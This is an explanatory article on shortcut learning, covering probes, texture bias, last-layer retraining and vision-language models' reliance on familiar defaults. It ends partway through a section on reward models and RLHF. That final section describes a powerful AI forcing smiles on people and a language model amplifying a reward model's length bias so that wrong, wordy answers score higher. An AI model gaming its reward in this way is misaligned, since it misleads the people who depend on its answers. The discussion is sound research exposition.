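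On the direct questions, reasoning reduced Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3. Claude could therefore work out who did what even when the events were absurd, but without reasoning it often gave a more familiar answer. On the second kind of question, the gap with reasoning was 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

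The models' written reasoning sometimes contains the same mistake. In one example, Gemini had to identify what a bicycle did in an absurd sentence. Its reasoning relied on the familiar association and chose "cycled around" because that made sense, although the grammar required "orbited".

People also find these sentences hard. In a small pilot with 24 participants, accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% with one nested clause to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four. The pilot collected too few answers to show whether people rely on plausibility less than models do. The models in this study are well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

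### A sufficient cue or a missing ability

When a model scores well from the hypothesis alone, a cue in the hypothesis is enough to label many of the benchmark's items. A model that reads both sentences may still be able to compare them. A model that understands every pair and one that relies on negation and word overlap can both do well on MNLI, so their scores may not distinguish them.

HANS separates them better, but a model can fail on it either because it cannot represent the sentence structure or because training did not teach it to use that structure. The model that ignores word order receives the same information from "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor", so it cannot represent who paid. BERT receives word order, and other tests suggest that it encodes a good deal of syntax. Both models failed on swapped subjects and objects after ordinary training, but when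 McCoy and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data, only BERT learned to handle such pairs.

The retraining could have made BERT use information it already had, or taught it something new. McCoy and colleagues favour the first explanation and think MNLI provided too little evidence of how subjects and objects affect inference. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the model's answers alone, because they would be the same in either case.

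The newer language models reached 93% to 98% accuracy on new pairs without known cues, which is good evidence that they can draw inferences when the usual shortcuts are unavailable. However, those pairs were fairly easy, and few of them are likely to contain the same words in different roles. Researchers could test whether the models can distinguish those roles by using sentences with swapped nouns and replacing the nouns with symbols, so that neither word overlap nor familiar events would indicate the answer.

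Word overlap still affects how these models represent sentences. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that models often represent sentences with shared words but different meanings as more similar than true paraphrases. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found that some components of language models track who acted on whom, although this information influences the models' overall representation of a sentence less than it influences people's.

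## Inside the network: features encoded but not used

A classifier that neglects a feature may still encode it. If it does, adjusting the final layer can be enough to fix the classifier, but if the feature is missing, the earlier layers need more training.

### Reading a feature with a linear probe

Researchers usually look for encoded features with a linear probe. A researcher freezes a trained network, so that its weights no longer change, and records the activity of one layer for each input as a list of numbers, h. The probe gives each category k a score,

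s_k = w_k · h + b_k,

which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and picks the category with the highest score. Training adjusts only w_k and b_k. A weighted sum is a very simple operation, so a linear probe that works on new inputs shows that the layer already held the feature in an accessible form. A more powerful probe might compute the feature itself from other information in the layer.

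A successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode properties of a sentence that their task does not require. Networks can also fail to use information they need. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe of its final layer picked the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

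Probes also have a bias of their own, which Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace to the way they are trained. Training usually favours small weights, and a feature that varies little across inputs needs a large weight to affect the score. If λ_k is the variance of the layer's activity in direction k, and v_k is how strongly the score depends on that direction once all directions have the same variance, the penalty on the weights is

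Σ v_k² / λ_k.

A direction with a variance of 25 needs only a twenty-fifth of the squared weight that a direction with a variance of 1 needs to have the same effect on a linear classifier's output, so high variance is one form of availability. In artificial data, Holstege and colleagues gave a shortcut five times the scale of the core feature. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the core feature almost always did, but an ordinary linear classifier relied heavily on the shortcut and used random noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance, brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% when there were fewer noise features than examples.

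### Shape information in texture-biased networks

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) applied linear probes to two ImageNet networks, using the conflict images from the original texture-bias experiment, such as the cat with elephant skin. The table compares the networks' classifications with what the probes could decode from their convolutional layers. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

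| Network | Answered by shape | Shape decoded | Answered by texture | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 66.2% | 41.1% | 80.9% |

Both networks encoded much more about shape than their answers reflected. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture. The gap between the probes and the answers exaggerates how much shape information went unused, because the probes learned from conflict images labelled by shape, which the networks had never seen. Comparing layers avoids this problem. Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's last layers and after ResNet-50 averaged activity across the image, so both networks lost some of the shape information before they produced an answer.

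The design of these networks allows them to use shape. Hermann and colleagues trained both networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples.

They found that data augmentation, the practice of altering training pictures at random, had a larger influence. Standard training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph and often cut off the object's outline. Replacing these with centre crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of experiments, they kept random crops but made them larger, changed the colours, and added blur and noise. With stronger changes and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%.

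Weaker recognition of texture explains only part of this increase. The network labelled more conflict images by shape (38.3%, up from 11.7%) and fewer by texture (23.3%, down from 48.4%). Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 76.6% to 71.1%.

### Features that training suppresses

Texture-biased networks still encode a good deal of shape, but training can also suppress a useful feature. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour equally predictive, training suppressed shape. When they paired shape with texture instead, the networks favoured shape, and texture became harder to decode. In both cases, the networks favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training. The textures in these experiments were small printed patterns, so the result does not contradict the texture bias found with photographs, but it shows that networks do not always favour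 texture.

Another experiment used lists of 32 zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the first 16 digits could extract an easy feature. The other 16 carried a hard feature that no weighted sum could extract, because it depended on how the digits combined. When the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time and the hard feature 90% of the time, the network still relied more on the easy one.

Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better. But they could decode individual digits with about 80% accuracy, even digits in a half of the list that did not predict the label. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing the feature itself. A new final layer could not have fixed this network, because the hard feature was not there to use.

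### Subjects and verbs in BERT

The language model BERT seems to encode which noun is the subject of a sentence, yet it fails on inferences that depend on this. Goldberg (2019) tested subject-verb agreement in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* by hiding the verb in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad" and comparing BERT's scores for "is" and "are". Without extra training for this task, BERT gave the correct form the higher score in 97% of Wikipedia sentences that had one noun between subject and verb that differed in number from the subject. With four such nouns, it did so in 96% to 97% of sentences.

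Familiar combinations of words could explain part of this success. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 83% when random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, also tested nonsense sentences and found that BERT handled simple structures but failed when there was a single distracting noun. Goldberg's nonsense set included only 72 pairs with such nouns, so it is weak evidence against their result.

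After training on the MNLI inference dataset, BERT was wrong on every HANS pair that only swapped subject and object. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT already had the syntactic information it needed. If it did, a few examples should get BERT to use it, and the improvement should extend to other kinds of sentence.

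Min and colleagues made new training pairs by swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences. For example, they labelled "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as not implying "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, raised BERT's accuracy on swapped HANS pairs to 100%. Adding 101 pairs raised it only to 53%.

The improvement extended to other sentences. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on all the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading rose from 28% to 73%. On sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it rose from 41% to 89%, although the researchers had added no pairs to teach this structure. Adding pairs with scrambled words and random labels did not help. BERT had therefore probably encoded much of the relevant syntax without using it for inference. Passive sentences may be an exception, since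 accuracy on them reached only 13%.

### Retraining the last layer

In a typical image classifier, the last layer is itself a linear classifier that works on the activity of the layer before it. Kirichenko and colleagues used this fact to repair networks that rely on shortcuts. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set in the usual way.
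2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-back examples, using all of the smallest group and equally many from each other group. In Waterbirds, the background then no longer predicts the type of bird.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.
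5. Compare the worst-group accuracy of the original and repaired networks on new examples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In the CivilComments dataset, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the incidental cue is whether a comment mentions a group such as Muslims or women.

| Dataset | Incidental cue | Original last layer | New last layer |
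|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Celebrity hair colour | Gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

The new layer can only form weighted sums of the numbers the frozen network produces. If those numbers were the same for a gull and a sparrow in front of the same forest, no weights could separate the two birds. A rule based on the background would score 0% on the worst group, but the new layer classified 92.9% of it correctly. The frozen network must therefore have encoded the difference between the birds, while the original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

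Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with plain grey backgrounds support this, even for a network trained on pictures in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on birds against plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

### What pretraining and the balanced set contribute

When bird and background always match, a network can use either one to predict the labels. But these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they could probably distinguish birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

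Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained networks on Waterbirds from random starting weights. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3% on pictures where the bird and background did not match. Kirichenko and colleagues had gained 18 points with a pretrained network, although they used a larger network and a slightly different measure. This suggests that pretraining supplied much of the ability to recognise birds. However, pretraining is not always necessary. Chew and Wang also trained networks from random weights on UrbanCars, a dataset with several incidental cues, and there retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 73.0% to 87.1%.

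In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of rare groups in both the original training data and the set used to retrain the last layer. Retraining produced significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data.

Last-layer retraining therefore depends on somebody knowing which cue is incidental, here the background, and choosing examples that break its link to the label. Those examples supply an implicit default that the original labels left out or barely expressed, that a waterbird in a forest is still a waterbird.

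The original training data often contain some of this information, as the mismatched pictures in Waterbirds do. Whitening uses no balanced set or background labels, and Holstege and colleagues report that it made linear classifiers rely less on incidental cues on standard benchmarks.

### When retraining falls short

Retraining the last layer removes only part of the texture bias. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on stylised images, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on stylised images gives a shape bias of 81.4%.

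One obstacle is that a network can mix core and incidental features before they reach the last layer. Chew and Wang studied this in pictures with a handwritten digit next to an object, where the digit was the shortcut. They replaced either the object or the digit with one from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. The object's share of the influence was

E_object / (E_object + E_digit),

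where E is the average change in output after replacing that part. This share was 69.9% for the original network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. It was 95.6% for a network trained on pictures in which the digit did not predict the label.

Chew and Wang traced much of the problem to average pooling, the step after which Hermann and colleagues found less shape information in ResNet-50. Pooling replaces a filter's responses at all positions with their average. If a filter responds to the object at some positions and to the digit at others, pooling combines these separate responses into a single number.

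A linear layer can sometimes undo this mixing. Suppose one filter's average is b + g and another's is b − g, where b comes from the object and g from the digit. Adding the two removes g. If both filters produce b + g, no weighted sum can separate b from g. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small module that learns which positions to emphasise, and trained the module and the last layer together on the balanced set. The object's share of the influence rose to 95.2%. The module gave no clear advantage on coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same positions.

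Earlier layers can also retain useful information that the last layer has lost. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on different layers of frozen networks, using examples from the shifted data. For ResNets, the best earlier layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate than the last on coloured digits. For vision transformers, the advantage was only 1.1 points.

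These problems may matter more outside standard benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but the retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Frozen networks and full training

A new last layer can also learn a shortcut, even if the frozen network encodes the core feature well. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, one for each of the ten categories. They varied how often the texture matched the object during training, then tested classifiers on pictures in which the two did not match.

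They compared training only a linear classifier on frozen features to training two image networks in full. The frozen features came from six pretrained networks, with raw pixels as a baseline. The table shows how often the classifiers chose the object's category and how often the texture's.

| Texture matched object in training | Frozen: object | Frozen: texture | Full training: object | Full training: texture |
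|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The frozen features were the same in every row, so only the examples used to train the linear classifier can explain the differences. The features contained enough information for the classifier to identify 56.9% of the objects when texture was uninformative in training, but it mostly followed texture when texture always matched the label. Lowering the quality of the training pictures did not help if texture still predicted the label, and classifiers trained on the frozen features then identified only 5.6% of the objects.

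A partly reliable texture hurt the fully trained networks more than the frozen classifiers. When the match rose from 10% to 75%, the frozen classifiers kept 79% of their accuracy on objects, while the fully trained networks kept 29%. Pretraining may explain much of this difference, since the fully trained networks were worse at recognising objects even when the texture was useless. The scores also do not show whether full training removed information about the objects or only gave it less weight.

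Park and colleagues then continued training the full networks on pictures where the texture was a reliable cue. The networks that had first learned with an uninformative texture lost their advantage within one pass through the new data, after which they chose the object in 4.7% of conflicting pictures and the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they chose the texture every time. In this experiment, early training without the shortcut did not protect the networks once the shortcut became reliable, though the overlays are artificial and natural textures may be harder to learn.

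## Vision-language models and newly taught categories

The label "waterbird" gives a picture's category but not the features that put it there. A description can add that waterbirds have webbed feet, or that they are still waterbirds in a forest. Models that learn from text as well as images could therefore learn some of the default assumptions about a category that labels leave out. Many of these models also follow instructions, so a user can tell them which feature to rely on, or teach them a new category with one labeled picture.

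### What a description adds to a label

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two ways of bringing language into the training of an ordinary image classifier. The explicit method uses one written description for each category, which a language model converts into a list of numbers. Training then adds this term to the usual loss:

(1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

Here N is the number of images in a batch. S_v lists how similar the network's activity is for each pair of images, and S_l lists how similar their category descriptions are. If two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 but the network's activity for the two images has a similarity of 0.3, the pair adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the sum. The network therefore learns to respond similarly to images whose categories have similar descriptions. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, this method raised accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6%.

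On Waterbirds, the explicit method raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 12.5% to 18.2%, but the content of the descriptions can hardly explain this gain. Waterbirds has only two categories, so S_l contains two values: 1 for images of the same category and another number for images of different categories. That number can't direct a network towards feet or beaks. The added term may have helped because it rewards similar activity for all waterbirds, whatever the background. The implicit method passes image features through a fixed piece of a language model and uses no descriptions, yet it did slightly better, at 20.2%.

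Vision-language models learn from far more text. Most join an image encoder, often taken from CLIP, to a large language model. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, an added layer converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model answers questions about the picture. The captions used to train the encoder also leave out what their writers take for granted.

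### Moving the shape bias with a prompt

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed vision-language models the images in which shape and texture conflict, asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories. The models' shape bias averaged 61.6%, compared with 22% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 96% for people. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average was 63.9%.

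Most of this preference for shape seems to come from the image encoder. CLIP by itself has a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of 11 vision-language models with its own image encoder. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, some higher and some lower.

The language model affects how strongly one cue dominates the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues could read the answer probabilities of three models, and in these nearly all the probability went to a single answer. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. They conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model effectively discards one.

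They then tried to change the shape bias with prompts such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had another language model search for better prompts, using the measured shape bias as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Asking for texture generally changed the answers more than asking for shape, perhaps because the models were already biased towards shape. The search used the same images as the final test, so the prompts it found might work less well on new images.

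People's shape bias is also hard to change through instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues asked participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only to about 70%. However, no prompt raised InternVL-Chat's shape bias close to people's usual level.

### Which cues a prompt can reach

Newer models follow some instructions about visual cues almost perfectly. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven kinds of conflict between cues in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, none of them between shape and texture. Each picture combines photographs of different objects, or a photograph and a conflicting word, so the model's answer shows which cue it followed. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B followed five of these cues, as a share of answers that matched any cue in the picture.

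| Cue to follow | Neutral question | Best prompt | Five examples | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of the picture | 53% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Word written over the object | 12% | 99% | 3% | 98% |
| Picture partly hidden behind another | 47% | 63% | 47% | 97% |
| Fine detail | 44% | 58% | 52% | 87% |
| Red colour channel | 33% | 33% | 33% | 45% |

Examples worked much worse than instructions. When the examples always followed the written word, the four models tested could explain the rule in 74% to 100% of cases when asked, but they applied it to at most 39% of the test pictures.

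Linear probes help explain why some prompts failed. In every model, they identified the left and right objects, or the object and the word, with 96% to 99% accuracy. Their accuracy was at most 86% for pictures in front and behind, 72% for coarse and fine detail, and 49% for the colour channels.

The information was sometimes accessible even when probe accuracy was low. The learned tokens in the last column are 32 vectors that the researchers added to the image inside the encoder and trained to favour one cue, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. With these tokens, Qwen3.5-9B followed the partly hidden picture 97% of the time. The encoder could therefore pass on the necessary information, but ordinarily not in a form that a prompt could use. A prompt can supply a missing default only if the relevant feature reaches the language model and the user knows to state it.

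### Ninety objects with invented names

A newly invented category gives a cleaner test of which defaults a model adds. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of 90 objects and gave each object an invented name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Thirty combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, or a lion and feathers. The other thirty resembled nothing in the real world.

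The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps, which produced 19,176 images. Five of the changes affected only the image's colour, size or quality. The other six deformed the object, added parts, removed parts, changed its surface texture, replaced the background or made the drawing style cruder.

Three tests measured how far models extended the new names. In the naming test, a model saw the original object with its new name, four other captioned pictures and an altered version of the object, whose name it had to fill in. Another test measured the probability that open models gave to the new name. In the rating test, a model saw the original and an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have the new name. Thirty people also did the rating test on 800 pairs of pictures, with three ratings per pair.

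The five models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than current models, whose errors may differ in size.

In the naming test, models used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones. GPT-4o mini, for example, strongly tended to call a familiar object by its ordinary name. Similarly, children are reluctant to accept a second name for something they can already name.

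In the rating test, added parts, missing parts and deformed shapes drew the most negative ratings from both people and models. Changes of texture, colour and background mattered less. Across 56 combinations of change and severity, the rank correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

A high rank correlation means that people and models put the changes in a similar order, but they can still disagree about which pictures to accept. If people rate three pictures 6, 4 and 2 and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5, the correlation is perfect, although the model accepts a picture that people reject. In the actual results, people's average ratings had fallen below 3 by the tenth step of deforming an object or removing its parts, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. People and models gave similar ratings for texture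 and colour.

### How much of the over-extension is real

Some of the models' high ratings may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of unrelated objects and asked whether both objects in each pair could have the same new name. It most often answered 3, "somewhat disagree", but answered 6, "agree", for 30% of the pairs. Human participants were shown unrelated pairs as attention checks, and every participant rejected them. Qwen2-VL's ratings therefore exaggerate how broadly it would apply a name, and nobody ran this check on the other four models.

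The rating and naming tests also measure partly different things. Their results had a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's pattern of ratings was the closest to people's, yet those ratings poorly predicted when it would use the new name itself.

The greater sensitivity to shape is also hard to interpret, because a step of one kind of change isn't equivalent to a step of another. To change texture, the researchers blended the original picture with a retextured one, so the picture at step 10 of 20 is still half original. To change shape, they told an image generator to "strongly deform, warp, or mutate" the object, then repeated the instruction on the result. Ten such steps can leave very little of the original. People and models may therefore have penalised shape changes more heavily in part because those changes were larger. This does not explain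 why people were stricter than the models, since both saw the same pictures.

The pictures are also imperfect. Tür and colleagues checked 100 pairs of consecutive steps and found a missing or unwanted change in 18 of them.

### Defaults held too firmly

Vision-language models can also make the opposite mistake and report a familiar object's usual features when the picture shows otherwise. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of birds and mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chess sets and game boards. They asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" In a preliminary test, all five models were right on every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version of the object.

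The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about the same as guessing. They averaged 11.4% on the six counting tasks alone and 2.1% on counting animals' legs.

Vo and colleagues also trained linear probes on image encoders, and the probes identified the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. They suggest that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The evidence is indirect because the five models in the main experiment are commercial systems whose internal activity outsiders cannot probe. The probes may also have responded to traces of the editing that added the leg.

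Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and reduced the share of usual answers to 35.1%. The background therefore seems to help trigger the usual answer, much as grass can help trigger the label "cow". But some pictures may also be hard to read, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used clearer pictures and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes.

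The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so most of their errors were not ordinary miscounts. They gave the usual number more often when the picture had fewer parts than usual (64% to 67% of answers) than when it had more (22% to 36%).

Models that were accurate on normal pictures, which show the usual number, were not necessarily better at counting in altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, had the highest accuracy on altered pictures, 64.6%. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for the main tests. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 percentage points, and the researchers did not try it with the two commercial models.

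A warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the object harder to recognise. Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the default.

Alzahrani and colleagues also increased the attention weights on the relevant parts of the image, so that those parts contributed more to the model's calculations. This raised the open models' average accuracy by 3.3 points without adding any information, so the models had been underusing some of the information they already received. But the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, and the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures, so most of the failure remains unexplained.

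The size of the problem varies with the task. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the usual answer for 84.5% of altered pictures in a counting test, 66.3% of altered medical images, and 14.5% of altered industrial images. Models can therefore avoid the usual answer in some settings, though not reliably.

### Too loose and too firm

An implicit default is useful when a picture leaves something out. If a sofa hides a dog's back legs, it is sensible to assume that the dog has four legs. The models in the counting studies relied too heavily on this default, applying it even when all the legs were visible. In the naming study, people assumed that a new object's parts and shape mattered to its name, although nobody had told them so. The models also treated parts and shape as relevant, but gave them too little weight and continued to accept the name after much of the structure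 had gone.

One of Vo and colleagues' tests suggests that models can hold new defaults firmly, as they do old ones. The test used grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed an invented pattern, except in one cell, so the default came from the picture itself. When asked about that cell, the models answered correctly 22.4% of the time and gave the number that fitted the pattern 43.5% of the time.

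Both errors could come from relying on overall resemblance. A five-legged dog closely resembles an ordinary dog, and a new object missing some of its parts may still look much like the original. A model that relies mainly on this resemblance would give the usual number of legs for the dog and accept the new name for the incomplete object. The small improvement from blurring the rest of the object fits this explanation, but the two kinds of study used mostly different models and asked different questions. For example, it is correct to call a five-legged dog a "dog" but wrong to answer that it has four legs.

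Researchers could test the explanation by teaching a model a name for a new object with three prongs, then showing it one with five. They could ask the model how many prongs the second object has and whether the name still applies. The answers would help distinguish a model that fails to detect the change from one that detects it but treats it as irrelevant to the name.

### Changes that leave the kind intact

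Tür and colleagues found one sign that people judged more than resemblance. By the final step, people rated altered versions of the unfamiliar objects two points lower than altered versions of the familiar ones, while models rated both about the same. They connect this with psychological essentialism, the belief that things have a hidden essence, which would survive a change in appearance.

One simpler explanation is that people have seen many chairs and know how much chairs vary, but had seen only one picture of each new object. Another is that the new objects may have changed more, because according to Tür and colleagues, the image generator had more trouble altering familiar objects. This second explanation is incomplete, because the models were given the same pictures and did not show the difference.

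Keil's raccoon is a stricter test because its appearance changes completely and only the story indicates that it is still a raccoon. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested how readily people and GPT models extend a property from one category, such as cats, to another, such as lions. This related study used only words and did not describe any change of appearance.

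GPT-4 matched most of the patterns in people's judgments. One exception was that people were less convinced that bees have a property when told that both flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do. Han and colleagues think this effect depends on reasoning about why someone chose those examples.

Few studies have tested whether vision-language models share the default in Keil's stories. An experiment could teach a model the names of two invented animals and then show it a picture that looks like the second. Experimenters would tell the model either that doctors had altered an animal of the first kind to look this way, or that the animal was born looking this way to parents of the second kind. A model that shares the older children's default should name the same picture differently in the two cases. For human-made objects, it should treat an alteration as something that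 can change what the object is.

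## Reward models and agents: does the pattern carry over to learned values?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments about which behaviour is better. Some AI safety researchers argue that values learned in this way can go wrong for the same reasons as a classifier's categories. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any collection of human judgments fits many different rules.
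2. Training selects among those rules partly by how easy they are to learn.
3. The easiest rule often omits things that people take for granted and leave unstated.
4. A value learned from examples may therefore lack something that every judge assumed.

Experiments on classifiers support the premises for images and sentences. The premises may not hold for judgments about behaviour, because these cover more kinds of situation and the systems that learn from them usually start as language models that already encode a great deal about people. The conclusion is also only that a default may be missing, with no estimate of how often that happens or how much harm would follow.

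### An AI trained on smiles

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned to reward more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not make such an obvious mistake.

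Yudkowsky answered in his essay *Magical Categories* that a machine can detect the difference between a smiley and a human face, but this doesn't settle whether the smiley counts as a smile. Suppose the training pictures show smiling people, labelled as smiles, and frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled as something else. A rule that counts smileys as smiles and a rule that excludes them would both label every training picture correctly. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do, but that knowledge didn't affect the labels because the training pictures included no smileys. Someone sorting artworks might want a different rule, one that counts the painted Mona Lisa as smiling.

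Yudkowsky also counts the possible rules for classifying images. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two categories. Each labelled image eliminates only half of the remaining rules.

The count supports the premise that many rules fit the judgments, but it applies equally to cats, which networks learn to recognise quite well. The smiley example also holds only if training favours a rule that includes smileys, which Yudkowsky did not test. He illustrates the danger with a story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy weather, and he acknowledges that the story may not be true.

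He adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not make the proposal safe, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a different problem, which comes from rewarding smiles instead of happiness.

### Reward models as classifiers

Today's closest equivalent to Hibbard's smile detector is a reward model, a network that gives a score, r, to each answer a language model might produce. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which a person, or sometimes another model, has chosen the better one. It is in effect a classifier of which answer people prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

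P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose that when two answers are equally correct and one has 100 extra words, people choose the longer one 70% of the time, perhaps because it explains more. A reward model can fit these choices by adding ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847 points for every 100 words. Suppose people also choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 88% of the time, which makes correctness worth about 2 points. A wrong answer with 300 extra words then scores 3 × 0.847 − 2 = 0.54 points more than the correct one, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 63% of the time. People may have assumed that extra words can't make up for a wrong answer, but their choices didn't show this because they never compared such a pair.

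In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by

e^(r/β),

where a smaller β lets the language model move further from its starting point. With β = 0.2, the 0.847 points for 100 extra words make the longer answer e^(0.847/0.2), or about 69, times more likely than before relative to the shorter one. A mild preference among the judges can therefore become a strong habit in the language model.

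### What raises the score

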